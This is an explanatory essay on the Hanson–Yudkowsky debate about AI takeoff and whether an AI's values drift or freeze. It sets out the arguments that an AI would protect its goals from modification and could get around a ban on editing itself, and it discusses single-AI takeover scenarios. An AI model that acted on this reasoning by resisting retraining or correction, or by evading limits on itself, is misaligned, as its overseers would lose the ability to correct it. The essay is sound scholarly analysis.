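# Changing values or fixed goals: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff and the evidence since

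## The debate of 2008 to 2013 and its two forecasts about values

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was a disagreement between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how machines at least as intelligent as people would arrive, and who or what would run the world afterwards. It began in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog the two men shared, moved to a live event in 2011 and more or less ended with an ebook in 2013. They argued mostly about speed and concentration, and whether one machine would race ahead of everyone or many would improve together. They also disagreed about a related question, whether values would keep changing. Hanson thought the minds that come after us would go on changing what they want, as people have, while Yudkowsky thought the winning machine's values would at some point become fixed.

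Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, held a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had helped to found in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. There he worked on Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose values are good and can be proved to stay good. MIRI published the record of the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

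### How the exchange ran

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued briefly in June 2008. Hanson reopened the debate on 12 November with a parable about UberTool Corp, a company that has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build tools for building better tools, and he understood what they would look like long before most people did. But his team never dominated an industry, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community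 as well as a few big ones.

On 18 November, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed what he took to be common ground. Machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, its impact would be almost unprecedented, and some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. The two disagreed most about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Even so, Hanson later said that somebody ought to be working on Yudkowsky's problem, and that he was glad it was Yudkowsky.

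Posts went back and forth until the middle of December, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. For weeks the argument was mostly about growth rates and historical analogies. In December each man finally set down in one place what he expected future minds to want, Hanson on the 9th and Yudkowsky in reply on the 11th.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. (Dai and Crowley's LessWrong page, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, gives Wednesday 30 June, but the Wednesday of that week was the 29th.) Yudkowsky spoke for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists had of theirs. The audience favoured him by 45 to 40 beforehand and went against him by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided.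 Hanson claimed the win, but added that it probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates. The result has even less bearing on values, because the motion was about who would come out ahead. Yudkowsky remarked in closing that they had not discussed whether the outcome would look bad from a human point of view.

The ebook came out two years later. It contains the posts, a transcript of the evening, a long summary by Kaj Sotala that presents both cases in a more orderly form, and Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a technical report on the dynamics of AI takeoff. Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, found that the summary was fair but contained little new, and recommended the report for stating Yudkowsky's arguments more rigorously.

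Haggstrom, a statistician, also noticed that Hanson extends patterns from the past, while Yudkowsky looks for a mechanism and works out what it would do in conditions nobody has seen. He found Yudkowsky somewhat more persuasive, and thought Hanson had too few past jumps in economic growth to extrapolate from. But he was not sure Yudkowsky had ever properly answered the Engelbart case. The two forecasts about values differ in the same way. Hanson starts from the fact that values have always changed, and Yudkowsky from what a mind would do if it could rewrite itself reliably.

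### Foom, singletons and ems

*Foom*, or hard takeoff, is a very fast rise in one AI's abilities, driven by the AI improving itself. Yudkowsky explained it with the example of a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, the total interest collected grows in a straight line, y = mt. If the investor reinvests it, the interest earns interest too, so dy/dt = my and the total grows as e^(mt). Human researchers build on earlier knowledge, but their brains stay the same. An AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would use its discoveries to improve the system making them. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to stall or to accelerate very quickly, and thought a smooth path between the two unlikely. He declined to predict the shape of the curve. He and Hanson often spoke of a foom lasting a week, but Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if it lasted two years.

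Hanson also expected rapid growth, but he doubted that it would happen in one place. He projected from the long history of growth that a new economic era would come, possibly within the century, in which the world economy would double every week to month. He gave a quarter to a half chance that this historical pattern would break down.

If it did, the result could be a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-maker and no effective rival. A superintelligence that alone possessed advanced nanotechnology would count. Yudkowsky pointed out that a federated world government with its own military would also count, so a singleton need not be a machine. In "Evolved Desires", posted on 5 December, Hanson used the idea to divide all possible futures into two kinds. Either one integrated power chooses the future of everything, or conflicting powers each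 look for ways to perpetuate themselves.

Hanson thought the competitive future was much more likely, and he expected it to start with *ems*, or whole-brain emulations, which are software that reproduces particular human brains from scans. Making an em requires a good enough scan, a good enough model of how brain cells behave and a cheap enough computer, but not a theory of intelligence. Hanson therefore guessed that ems would arrive before hand-coded AI, in two to six decades. Ems' owners could copy them, back them up and run them at different speeds.

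Ems were also the point on which Hanson partly conceded. He said at Jane Street that an emulation that is almost right does not work at all. If the last missing piece arrived when computers were already cheap, the first team to finish could run many ems at once and gain a dangerous lead, though he thought this relatively unlikely.

### Hanson's forecast: values go on changing

A *terminal value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Early in the debate, Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for an agent's terminal values and final behaviour, not how much power it had. He said a mind more powerful than any other could be perfectly Friendly if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. Hanson then reworded his post.

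*Value drift* occurs when the values of an agent, a lineage or a society change over time in ways that those who held the earlier values did not choose in advance. Hanson expected this, though he never built his forecast around the phrase.

Hanson set out the forecast in "Two Visions of Heritage". By heritage he meant the innovations, beliefs and values that each era passes to the next. It includes the design of cells, bodies and human minds, and the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Most of it, he wrote, is modular "content", including values, that competition has produced and that accumulates steadily within a few basic designs. Older layers of heritage grow more slowly than newer ones, so people switch to the newer when they can, as they did when they gave up hunting for farming. Within a century they might give up biological brains for industrial hardware and become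 ems, relying far less on the heritage of the body but still heavily on that of mind and industry. Later, someone could make AIs by moving the contents of minds into new designs. Throughout, he wrote, "our beliefs and values should continue to change".

Nobody steers this process, and Hanson gave no date at which it stops. Each step still keeps much of the one before, so the process is not a clean break with humanity. Hanson even allowed for a few "ancients", people of our own time who live on as ems at the margins of far-future worlds, on a tiny fraction of the income. When Yudkowsky asked for an example of a change in values, Hanson offered ems who are only mildly upset at dying while many recent copies of themselves live on. This is a modest change, an understandable adjustment of a familiar human attitude to a new circumstance, and it tells us less about what many further steps might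 do. Hanson added that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be.

### Yudkowsky's forecast: drift, then a freeze

In the same post, Hanson sketched the rival view as he understood it. In this view, a small team of geniuses designs a seed AI, which reinvents everything from scratch and takes over the world. It becomes a god that forever loves what its makers told it to love or, if they were unwise, turns the universe into a random horror. Yudkowsky answered that this did not represent his views "even poorly". Two days later, in "What I Think, If Not Why", he listed his positions without the arguments for them, though he said that leaving these out went tremendously against his grain.

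The list describes two kinds of foom. In the default kind, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that becomes able to improve itself haphazardly, through changes that are improvements on balance but "may introduce value drift". Once it is smart enough to guarantee the results of its own changes, "its values freeze (forever)". In the kind Yudkowsky hoped for, the builders of a Friendly AI have deep insight from the beginning, and the AI never makes a change that might alter its values. The guarantee that its values stay the same must hold through a billion self-modifications in a row. It covers the criterion the AI uses to search for actions, not the effects of those actions.

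In Yudkowsky's default case, an AI's values drift first and then freeze, so the common summary that Hanson predicted drift and Yudkowsky predicted fixed goals gets Yudkowsky wrong. He expected only a Friendly AI to be stable from the start, and he had admitted a few days earlier that he did not yet know how to build one.

The order matters for what can count as evidence. If an AI's values shift when its developers retrain it, or drift over a long run of work, that doesn't count against Yudkowsky's forecast, because he allowed for drift in systems below the threshold. A system that resists having its values changed gives his forecast little support unless it can also guarantee the effects of the changes it makes to itself. It would count heavily against him if a system past the threshold kept drifting, or if there were good reason to think that no system could ever pass it. Hanson's forecast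 would be in serious doubt if one power won and kept its values, or if his competing descendants settled on some set of values and stayed there.

The freeze preserves whatever values the AI has when it crosses the threshold, and the drift beforehand makes those values hard for its builders to foresee. In Yudkowsky's stock examples, an AI turns galaxies into paperclips or, if someone has tried to teach it to value happiness from pictures of smiling people, into tiny molecular smiley faces.

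Yudkowsky also did not intend a Friendly AI to simply hold its programmers' opinions, and he complained at some length that Hanson had misunderstood him on this. Under his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, the first AI would work out what the whole human species would want on reflection, then replace its own code with new code that had the most coherent support in that result. This seems slightly at odds with the promise never to alter the AI's values. He probably meant that the code would change but the criterion for choosing it would stay the same. In any case, this is not value drift, because the builders choose the procedure in advance.

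The two men also differed on where drift happens. Yudkowsky described it inside one machine as it edits itself, possibly over weeks, while Hanson described it across a whole population of minds and their successors, as some leave more copies than others.

### Six claims to check

Each forecast bundles together several claims, and Hanson could turn out right about some of them and Yudkowsky about the rest.

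Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about competition than the tone of their posts suggests. In "Singletons Rule OK", from 30 November, Yudkowsky described a future with many powers, any of which could attack any other, and no central system of property rights. He expected the vast majority of agents in it to degenerate into replicators scrabbling for resources on a frontier, and he called that future obviously abhorrent. So he accepted that competition can transform agents, but he did not think serious competition would survive a foom.

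They disagreed more sharply about testing. Hanson suggested on 5 December that project leaders who took the danger seriously would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow development enough to keep track of it. Yudkowsky replied that testing was no solution, because the situations an AI faces later are not drawn from the same pool as those in the test. Hanson then asked why watching an AI pass slowly through near-human levels should reveal nothing useful about its values at higher levels. If Yudkowsky is right, even careful measurements of the values of today's systems are poor evidence about the systems that matter most.

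| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| How many leading systems will there be? | Many, sharing and trading improvements | One, after a foom |
| Do values start out human-like? | Yes: ems copy human minds, and later AIs take over much of their content | Not by default; only if the builders achieve a Friendly AI |
| Does a system hold its values? | Not for good; values change as heritage accumulates | Not reliably at first, then permanently once it can guarantee its own changes; a Friendly AI does so throughout |
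| Do successors inherit values? | In large part, with changes at each step | Imperfectly before the threshold, exactly after it |
| Does competition reshape values? | Yes, for as long as there is competition | Yes among rivals, but a singleton has none |
| Do the values seen in a weak system predict those of a strong one? | Perhaps usefully, with testing and slow development | No; testing cannot settle it |

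## Why a self-improving AI was expected to end up with fixed goals

In 2008 Yudkowsky listed the freeze among his positions without defending it. A defence would have to explain why an AI would keep its current goals and how it could do so while rewriting itself. On the first question, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008), a few months before the debate, that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. Bostrom later made the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Yudkowsky knew that the second question was unanswered. He and his colleagues at MIRI took it up as a mathematical problem, which is still only partly solved.

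### From haphazard changes to a freeze

Yudkowsky's default story begins with an AI that can rewrite its own code but doesn't understand itself well. It makes a change, checks whether it now does better at some task, and keeps the change if it does. This check will catch most changes that make the AI stupider, but it can easily miss one that slightly changes the AI's goals. For example, a planning program might rate each plan with a slow, complicated estimate of how good the results would be, then switch to a quick estimate that has agreed with the slow one in every case so far. The program is now faster and passes all its tests, but in new cases it may pursue a different goal that nobody chose.

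In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a published talk based on the paper, Omohundro pointed out that designers may leave an early AI's goals implicit in some complicated algorithm. He thought that a system able to foresee its own later modifications would want to make its goals explicit, so that those modifications served them. But making the goals explicit risks changing them. Omohundro's example was a chess program that also plays checkers and has to decide how much weight to give each game. If the original design never settled this, it is not obvious whether the program is discovering its old values or acquiring new ones when it decides.

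The second stage begins when the AI can predict how a change to itself would affect everything it does later. It can then reject changes that would alter its goals and accept the rest. If it also has a reason to reject them, its values freeze from then on. The reason can exist long before the ability does, so even if an AI always wanted to keep its goals, they could drift for a while before freezing.

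Omohundro thought builders had no hope of skipping the dangerous stage by forbidding a capable AI to modify itself. If a change would serve its goals, the AI would look for a way around the ban. Even an AI with a built-in revulsion to editing its own source code could write a separate program to do the forbidden computations.

### The reason to keep one's goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both had in mind an agent that maximizes expected utility. Its *utility function* gives every outcome a number, and the agent takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by their probability.

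In an example adapted from one of Omohundro's, an AI wants books preserved. It counts +1 for each book it saves and −1 for each book it burns, and it expects to save 1,000 more. An arsonist offers it 100 rare books in exchange for permission to rewrite its goals, after which it would want to burn books and would burn 1,000. Refusing is worth 1,000 to the AI and accepting is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900, so it refuses. The rewritten AI would value the bargain at +900, but it doesn't exist yet, so the present AI makes the choice using its present utility function.

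Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because it is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it still wants it later. He called this *goal-content integrity*. He applied it only to final goals, since any sensible agent drops subgoals when it learns something new. He also thought it was in a sense more fundamental than survival. A software agent can copy itself or move to another machine, so it may care little about any particular copy as long as something with its goals carries on. This fits Yudkowsky's forecast that an AI's code may change beyond recognition while its values stay the same.

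The idea has some formal support. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow considered agents with randomly selected desires and found that rational choice is biased towards keeping those desires, as Bostrom had suggested. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also uses randomly generated goals, but it assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change, so its results cannot show whether an agent would keep its goals.

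An AI's reason to keep its goals can also be outweighed. Suppose the book-saving AI expects to save 1,000 books as it is, and finds an upgrade that would double that number but has a 10% chance of replacing its goal with one unrelated to books. Upgrading would save an expected 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 books, so it upgrades. If it finds ten such upgrades in a row, it should take them all, because the expected total is 1,000 × 1.8^10, or about 357,000 books. But the chance that it still cares about books at the end is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An agent can therefore value its goals exactly as Omohundro and Bostrom describe and still choose upgrades that will probably replace them. This is one way to make sense of Yudkowsky's drifting phase. It also means that whether the AI freezes its goals depends on how much growth it must give up to guarantee them.

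There are also cases in which an agent would change its goals on purpose. Omohundro gave three:

- The utility function might be about itself. An agent that wants its stored utility function to read zero does best by setting it to zero.
- Storing the function might be expensive, so that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use.
- The agent might add a taste for costly revenge and let its opponents see it, so that they leave it alone. Omohundro credited this one to Carl Shulman, who also contributed to the 2008 debate.

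Bostrom made similar exceptions for storage and for goals about one's own goals, and he developed the third case further. An agent might miss out on good deals because others don't trust it to keep its promises, so it might make promise-keeping a final goal that others can verify. Or others might prefer it to have different goals, and it might change its goals to suit them.

Omohundro thought of his three exceptions as unusual, and they are for a singleton, which has nobody to deter or bargain with. Among rivals who can inspect one another's code, though, such reasons to change goals might come up constantly. The argument for fixed goals is therefore stronger in the world Yudkowsky expected than in the one Hanson expected.

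Bostrom noted that humans, too, often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake later, without much liking children now. He suggested that such a person may already want to become someone who cares in that way, in which case the change serves a goal they already had.

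### An objection about timing

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argued that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Their argument rests on *means-rationality*, which requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has that end, so it does not violate this requirement by failing to pursue it. In their view, the agent never neglects a required means to a goal it holds at the time.

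*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints on the first day without pressing it, and on the second she no longer wants to paint, so on the paper's account she never acts against a goal she has. In a LessWrong discussion with the same title, a critic replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knowingly chooses not to get one.

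Another commenter put the difference in symbols, where V_t is the agent's values at time t and s_t is the state of the world. One kind of agent maximises E[Σ_t V_t0(s_t)], where t0 is the present. It scores every future state by the values it has now, and it resists changes to them. A second kind maximises E[Σ_t V_t(s_t)], scoring each future state by whatever values it will have by then. If it could, this agent would immediately rewrite its values into something trivially easy to satisfy.

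Southan replied in the discussion that the paper addressed only Omohundro and Bostrom's attempt to derive goal preservation from instrumental rationality alone, and that there could be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. The critics seem to have the better case for any agent that plans ahead and cares how the world turns out. But Southan and his colleagues are right that rationality alone doesn't make an agent like this, and an AI whose goals concerned only its current task might give them up without resisting.

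*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) exposes another gap with an argument about self-preservation that applies fairly well to goal preservation too. Agents usually have several final goals, and what serves one may not serve them all together. If the book-saving AI also wants to please its librarians, it may have good reason, all things considered, to let them change how it feels about books. The natural reply on Omohundro's behalf is that a utility function already weighs all the agent's goals against one another, so the agent would protect the whole function, but this works only if the agent has such a function.

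### A billion steps without a mistake

The arguments so far explain why an AI would try to keep its goals fixed, but Yudkowsky never took for granted that it could. He set his standard of a billion safe self-modifications in the comments under Hanson's post "Friendly Projects vs. Products", on 5 December 2008. He also thought the initial values had to be exactly right, because leaving out or distorting a single one could make the difference between utopia and dystopia. He believed both tasks required new mathematics, and that if no one had it, "all good guys are helpless".

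He was so strict because even a tiny chance of error compounds over many modifications. Suppose each modification has the same small chance p of altering the AI's values, independently of the others. The chance that the values survive n modifications is then (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) for small p. With a billion modifications and a one-in-a-billion chance of error at each, np = 1, so the chance of survival is e^(−1), or about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires np to be about 0.01, which means p must be about one in 10^11.

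| Chance of error per modification | Chance that values survive a billion modifications |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 10^(−434) |
| 1 in 100 million | about 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% |

Yudkowsky did not say where the billion came from, and it is probably best read as "a great many". If an AI reached its final form in a thousand large redesigns, an error rate of one in 100,000 per redesign would give it a 99% chance of making no errors. That requirement is much looser, though still strict for changes to a mind that nobody fully understands.

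The calculation also treats every mistake as permanent, but an AI could keep a copy of its original goals in a file, compare each new version of itself with the copy and undo any damage. Although a file is easy to copy accurately, this check could still fail, because what an AI pursues also depends on the code that reads the file, and the code that makes the comparison can go wrong too.

Testing could not establish error rates this low either. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 10^11, an engineer would need about 300 billion trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to be typical of the modifications still to come, and Yudkowsky had already told Hanson that they would not be.

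Yudkowsky hoped that a self-improving AI could rely on something like proof when it modified itself. He gave his reasons in June 2013, when he introduced a draft of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A proof is only as reliable as its axioms, so suppose there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false in some way that matters. The AI runs that risk once, however many modifications it makes, because if the axioms are true, the billionth proof is as safe as the first. Yudkowsky wrote that his aim was to keep any significant part of the total risk of catastrophe from recurring independently at each step, not to feel absolutely safe. He also limited the idea to certain kinds of change during early development, when an AI would be editing code on a computer chip, a highly predictable environment.

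### Tiling agents and Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated self-modification as building a successor and handing control to it. They called an agent *tiling* if it would approve building agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, which would in turn approve building others, like tiles repeating across a floor.

In the simplest version, the agent takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action will achieve its goal. It is now thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule with the same goal. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor may be cleverer than it is, and will face situations that the agent has not foreseen. It therefore has to reason in general terms:

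1. The successor will act only if it has a proof in T that its action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The problem is in the second step. The agent reasons in T, so it would need to prove in T that T is reliable, meaning that for every statement φ, "if T proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system like T can prove this for a given φ only if it also proves φ. One such φ is 0 = 1, so if T proved its own reliability, it would also prove that 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. An agent that reasons in a consistent T therefore can't complete the second step, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

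The agent can get past it by building a successor that reasons in a weaker system, since a strong system can often prove a weaker one reliable. But that successor can only approve one that is weaker still, and after finitely many handovers the line ends in an agent that cannot approve any successor. This is a bad result for a self-improving AI, which is supposed to get stronger with each version.

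Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered technical ways around the obstacle, refined at workshops that included Paul Christiano and Mihaly Barasz. One uses an endless descending sequence of systems, each of which can verify the next. Another, parametric polymorphism, writes the proofs in terms of an unspecified finite number of remaining steps, so parent and child can reason in the same form even though the child's number is one smaller. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said they had only partly solved the underlying puzzles. They extended the work to deterministic environments that the agent doesn't fully know, and made what they called a very crude extension to probabilities. They had no satisfactory rule for an agent that weighs probabilities or for one with limited computing power.

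One commenter doubted that any of this was relevant. You could equally model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights, the commenter wrote, so work on one particular model had only a tiny chance of mattering. Yudkowsky replied that research on a hard question has to start somewhere, and that he would welcome a paper showing how one economy could build another while keeping the prices of basic goods fixed. In the post itself, he had compared the work to chess, arguing that anyone who can't say how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a real chess machine. He admitted that the comparison might not hold for self-modifying AI. The commenter had a point, since today's leading AI systems are trained networks that do not decide what to do by proving theorems about their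 goals.

Progress since then has been slow. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* page lists further attempts from 2014, 2015 and 2018, including one titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". The most developed treatment of agents that weigh probabilities is *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In this paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if this trust holds from each moment to the next.

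Their agents use updateless decision theory, which roughly means choosing what one would have wanted to commit to before learning the details of one's situation. The first theorem assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that an agent's results depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. For every plan that involves self-modification, there is then a plan without it that produces the same outward behaviour and scores just as well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found the theorem unsatisfying because this agent picks its whole plan in a single calculation and so has no later decisions to trust.

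Demski and colleagues' strongest theorem covers an agent that decides case by case without knowing exactly what it will choose later. The theorem requires five assumptions, some of them severe. A modification may change only one response to one observation, and may not lead to further modifications. The agent must also know in advance how good its later choice will be, like knowing how strong your next chess move is before you have picked it. They described their results as sketches, and expected even the improved versions they hoped for to be "woefully unrealistic".

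The theorems make Omohundro's idea more precise by giving conditions under which an agent has no incentive to change itself. They put no limit on accidents, which the billion-step calculation was about. The fairness assumption also leaves out cases in which others can inspect an agent's goals and reward it for having certain ones, and these cases matter most if there are many competing AIs.

Nobody has shown whether an agent can guarantee that its values will survive unlimited self-modification. Löb's theorem rules out one kind of trust in one kind of agent. For its goals to become fixed, an AI much more capable than the people who have worked on this problem would have to solve it or find a way to do without a solution. It's reasonable to expect that such an AI would, but this is still a guess.

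### Whether there is a utility function to protect

Omohundro used what is now called a *coherence argument* to explain why an AI would have a neat utility function when humans do not. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You will keep travelling in circles, and if each trip costs $10, you will lose $30 every time you return to where you began. Anyone who notices can make money from you. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem shows more generally that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Markets and natural selection put pressure only on the inconsistencies that somebody is currently exploiting. Omohundro thought that a self-improving AI would go further, looking for every weakness it might have and removing each one unless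 the repair took too many resources.

The effort of being consistent matters more than Omohundro's argument suggests. Bostrom, who otherwise agreed with much of his case, noted that an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or simply declines to bet, loses little by having somewhat inconsistent beliefs, and may even gain by saving that effort. Demski and colleagues objected that these arguments assume a bookmaker who knows exactly as much as the agent, since anyone can lose money to someone better informed. But a bookmaker who can work out every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs knows more than an agent with limited time to think. They concluded that a realistic agent can't hope to rule out exploitation entirely and should aim to make it difficult.

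Another problem is that the theorem assumes the agent can rank any two outcomes. An AI might prefer 101 books to 100 but be unable to rank a certain painting against either pile. It could swap 101 books for the painting, then the painting for 100 books, and end up a book short. It can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up, and it still has no single utility function.

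Such an AI's goals might not stay fixed. If it were offered a change that would make it care a little more about paintings, and it had no preference between the future with the change and the future without it, it would have no reason to resist. Its values could drift for a long time within the gaps in its preferences, although the same rule would keep it from ending up with anything it definitely liked less than what it had given up. This limited drift is neither of the outcomes Yudkowsky described.

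The goal-preservation argument works only if the agent represents its goals in some form, uses them to judge possible futures and treats a change to them as a loss. Finding a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour does not show this, because one can be constructed for anything, even a kettle, by assigning 1 to the exact history it produces and 0 to every other. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would come to store their utility functions explicitly. Today's trained networks do not come with an explicit utility function, so experiments are needed to find out how firmly they hold their values.

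Even an explicit utility function can become unclear when the agent's picture of the world changes. Bostrom mentioned in a footnote that an agent may have to translate its goals into new terms when it revises its basic view of what exists. Suppose that an AI whose goal is to look after people meets its first ems and has to decide whether ten copies of one person count as ten people. The goal may not cover this case, because nobody had thought of it when they wrote the goal. Even if the AI could prove that its code would preserve the goal through all later modifications, it would still have to decide how the goal applied to ems.

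## Why competing descendants were expected to change their values

An AI that never changes its goals will still see them count for less and less if AIs with other goals make more copies of themselves. Hanson's forecast was about the values of the whole population of minds, so it could be right even if every agent protects its own goals. But he still had to explain what would change the population's values, and in which direction. He had been working on this question since at least 1997, argued about it with Carl Shulman and Yudkowsky in December 2008, and has changed his account considerably since then.

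### How values travel with heritage

Hanson thought that the innovations people inherit carry values with them. Farming probably illustrates what he meant. A band of foragers that takes up farming must learn to save some grain for seed. This habit depends on believing that the seed will grow and on valuing next year's harvest over relief from this month's hunger. Bands that eat their seed soon have to stop farming, and neighbours who copy the successful bands acquire the value along with the technique.

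When people replace one layer of heritage with another, their values tend to change too. In a much later essay, *Our Big Oops*, Hanson suggested that selection had turned foragers into farmers, and that people in rich societies have been returning to forager ways now that the pressure has eased. He thought this return was bringing more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, self-control, work, religion and fertility. If so, the forager layer survived beneath the farming one.

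In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, Hanson (2008) noted that growth in human history had sped up mainly in three sudden jumps. He expected the next jump to be worldwide, unless it came with a barrier to sharing information more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than those around early farming and industry. Such a barrier would also lead the winners to replace their rivals, who would otherwise copy the winners' methods and pick up some of their values.

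Ems would not need to eat, age or reproduce sexually, so values that depend on those things might weaken. Hanson also thought AIs might buy and sell parts of minds, so a skill or a taste could spread without the rest of the mind it came from.

### Selection, random drift and adjustment

Hanson described an em that is only mildly upset at dying while recent copies of it live on. Selection, random drift and adjustment to new conditions could each produce this attitude. Hanson did not distinguish between the three, but they have different causes and limits.

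Selection could change which values are common among ems (emulations of scanned human brains) if the people who volunteer for scanning differ in how they feel about being switched off. An employer with an afternoon's work to do would like to copy a worker and switch the copy off in the evening. Ems who dread this will refuse or demand more pay, so employers will make more copies of those who don't mind. Eventually most ems don't mind, although no individual em has changed its attitude. This works however the attitude passes from one generation to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that natural selection requires offspring to resemble their parents, whatever the reason for the resemblance.

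The speed depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose the ems who don't mind start at a share p₀ of the population and grow faster than the others by a fraction s per generation. Each generation multiplies the ratio between the two groups by 1 + s, so after n generations

pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = (1 + s)ⁿ × p₀/(1 − p₀).

A group that makes up 1% of the population is outnumbered 99 to 1. With a 5% advantage per generation, it reaches half the population after n generations, where 1.05ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99/ln 1.05, or about 94. An observer might miss most of this growth, because after 50 generations the group is still only about 10% of the population.

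| Growth advantage per generation | Generations to go from 1% to half |
|---|---|
| 1% | 462 |
| 5% | 94 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 11 |

Humans would need about 2,350 years for 94 generations of 25 years each. Ems that made a new generation of copies every month would need less than eight years. The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same, but it could shrink if the pay for short jobs falls once most ems accept them.

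Values can drift randomly even when the changes bring no advantage. For example, an em's attitude to being switched off might have no effect on its work, but a much-admired family of ems might happen to joke about it, others might copy them, and a later fashion might reverse the trend. When values change by independent random steps, their typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps take them ten times as far. Any realistic set of values can vary in three or more ways, so it may never return close to its starting point, as it would be certain to do if it could vary in only one or two.

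An em can adjust to being copied without changing its terminal values. Suppose it learns that someone made a thousand copies of it that morning, and works out that it would lose only an afternoon's memories if it were switched off. It may still want exactly what the original person wanted, for its life and projects to go on, and realize that they will. This seems to be the most natural reading of Hanson's example, so the example is rather weak support for his claim that values themselves would keep changing.

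Selection among rivals stops if one power wins. Adjustment would continue under a singleton, and so would random drift unless the singleton had something like the guarantee Yudkowsky imagined. Competition restrains random drift because lineages decline when their values move too far from what works. Hanson's 2008 forecast relied mostly on selection, while his recent work is mostly about what happens when selection is too weak to correct the drift.

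### Which preferences win

If competition shapes values, it should be possible to work out which values it favours. Hanson tried to do this in his post *Evolved Desires*. He thought it was very hard to forecast a future without knowing what its creatures want, and that formal models were already good enough to help.

Hanson first considered patience. In a sexually reproducing species, a parent shares half its genes with each child. A generation from now, the parent will be too old to reproduce, so any resources it saves until then can only help relatives who share half its genes. Hanson concluded that selection makes such creatures value resources half as much for each generation of delay, a discount of 2% to 3% a year for humans. Creatures that copy themselves whole don't have this reason to be impatient. Both kinds also discount for population growth, but the copiers should still be more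 patient.

Attitudes to risk depend on who shares the risk. A lineage with many members is not harmed much when one of them has bad luck, as long as others have good luck at the same time. Hanson therefore expected evolved creatures to be mildly concerned about car accidents, terrified of global catastrophe and indifferent to contests within their own lineage. By the same reasoning, selection would favor the calm about dying that he described in his ems, because a lineage of copies loses little when one copy stops.

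Risks that strike the whole lineage at once are different, because they can make the typical lineage shrink even while the average size grows. Suppose that in every generation a lineage takes a gamble that doubles it with probability 0.6 and cuts it to a fifth with probability 0.4. On average, the gamble multiplies its size by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.28, a gain of 28%. But over many generations, the lineage will double about 60% of the time and shrink about 40% of the time, so its typical growth factor is 2^0.6 × 0.2^0.4, or about 0.80, a loss of about 20% per generation.

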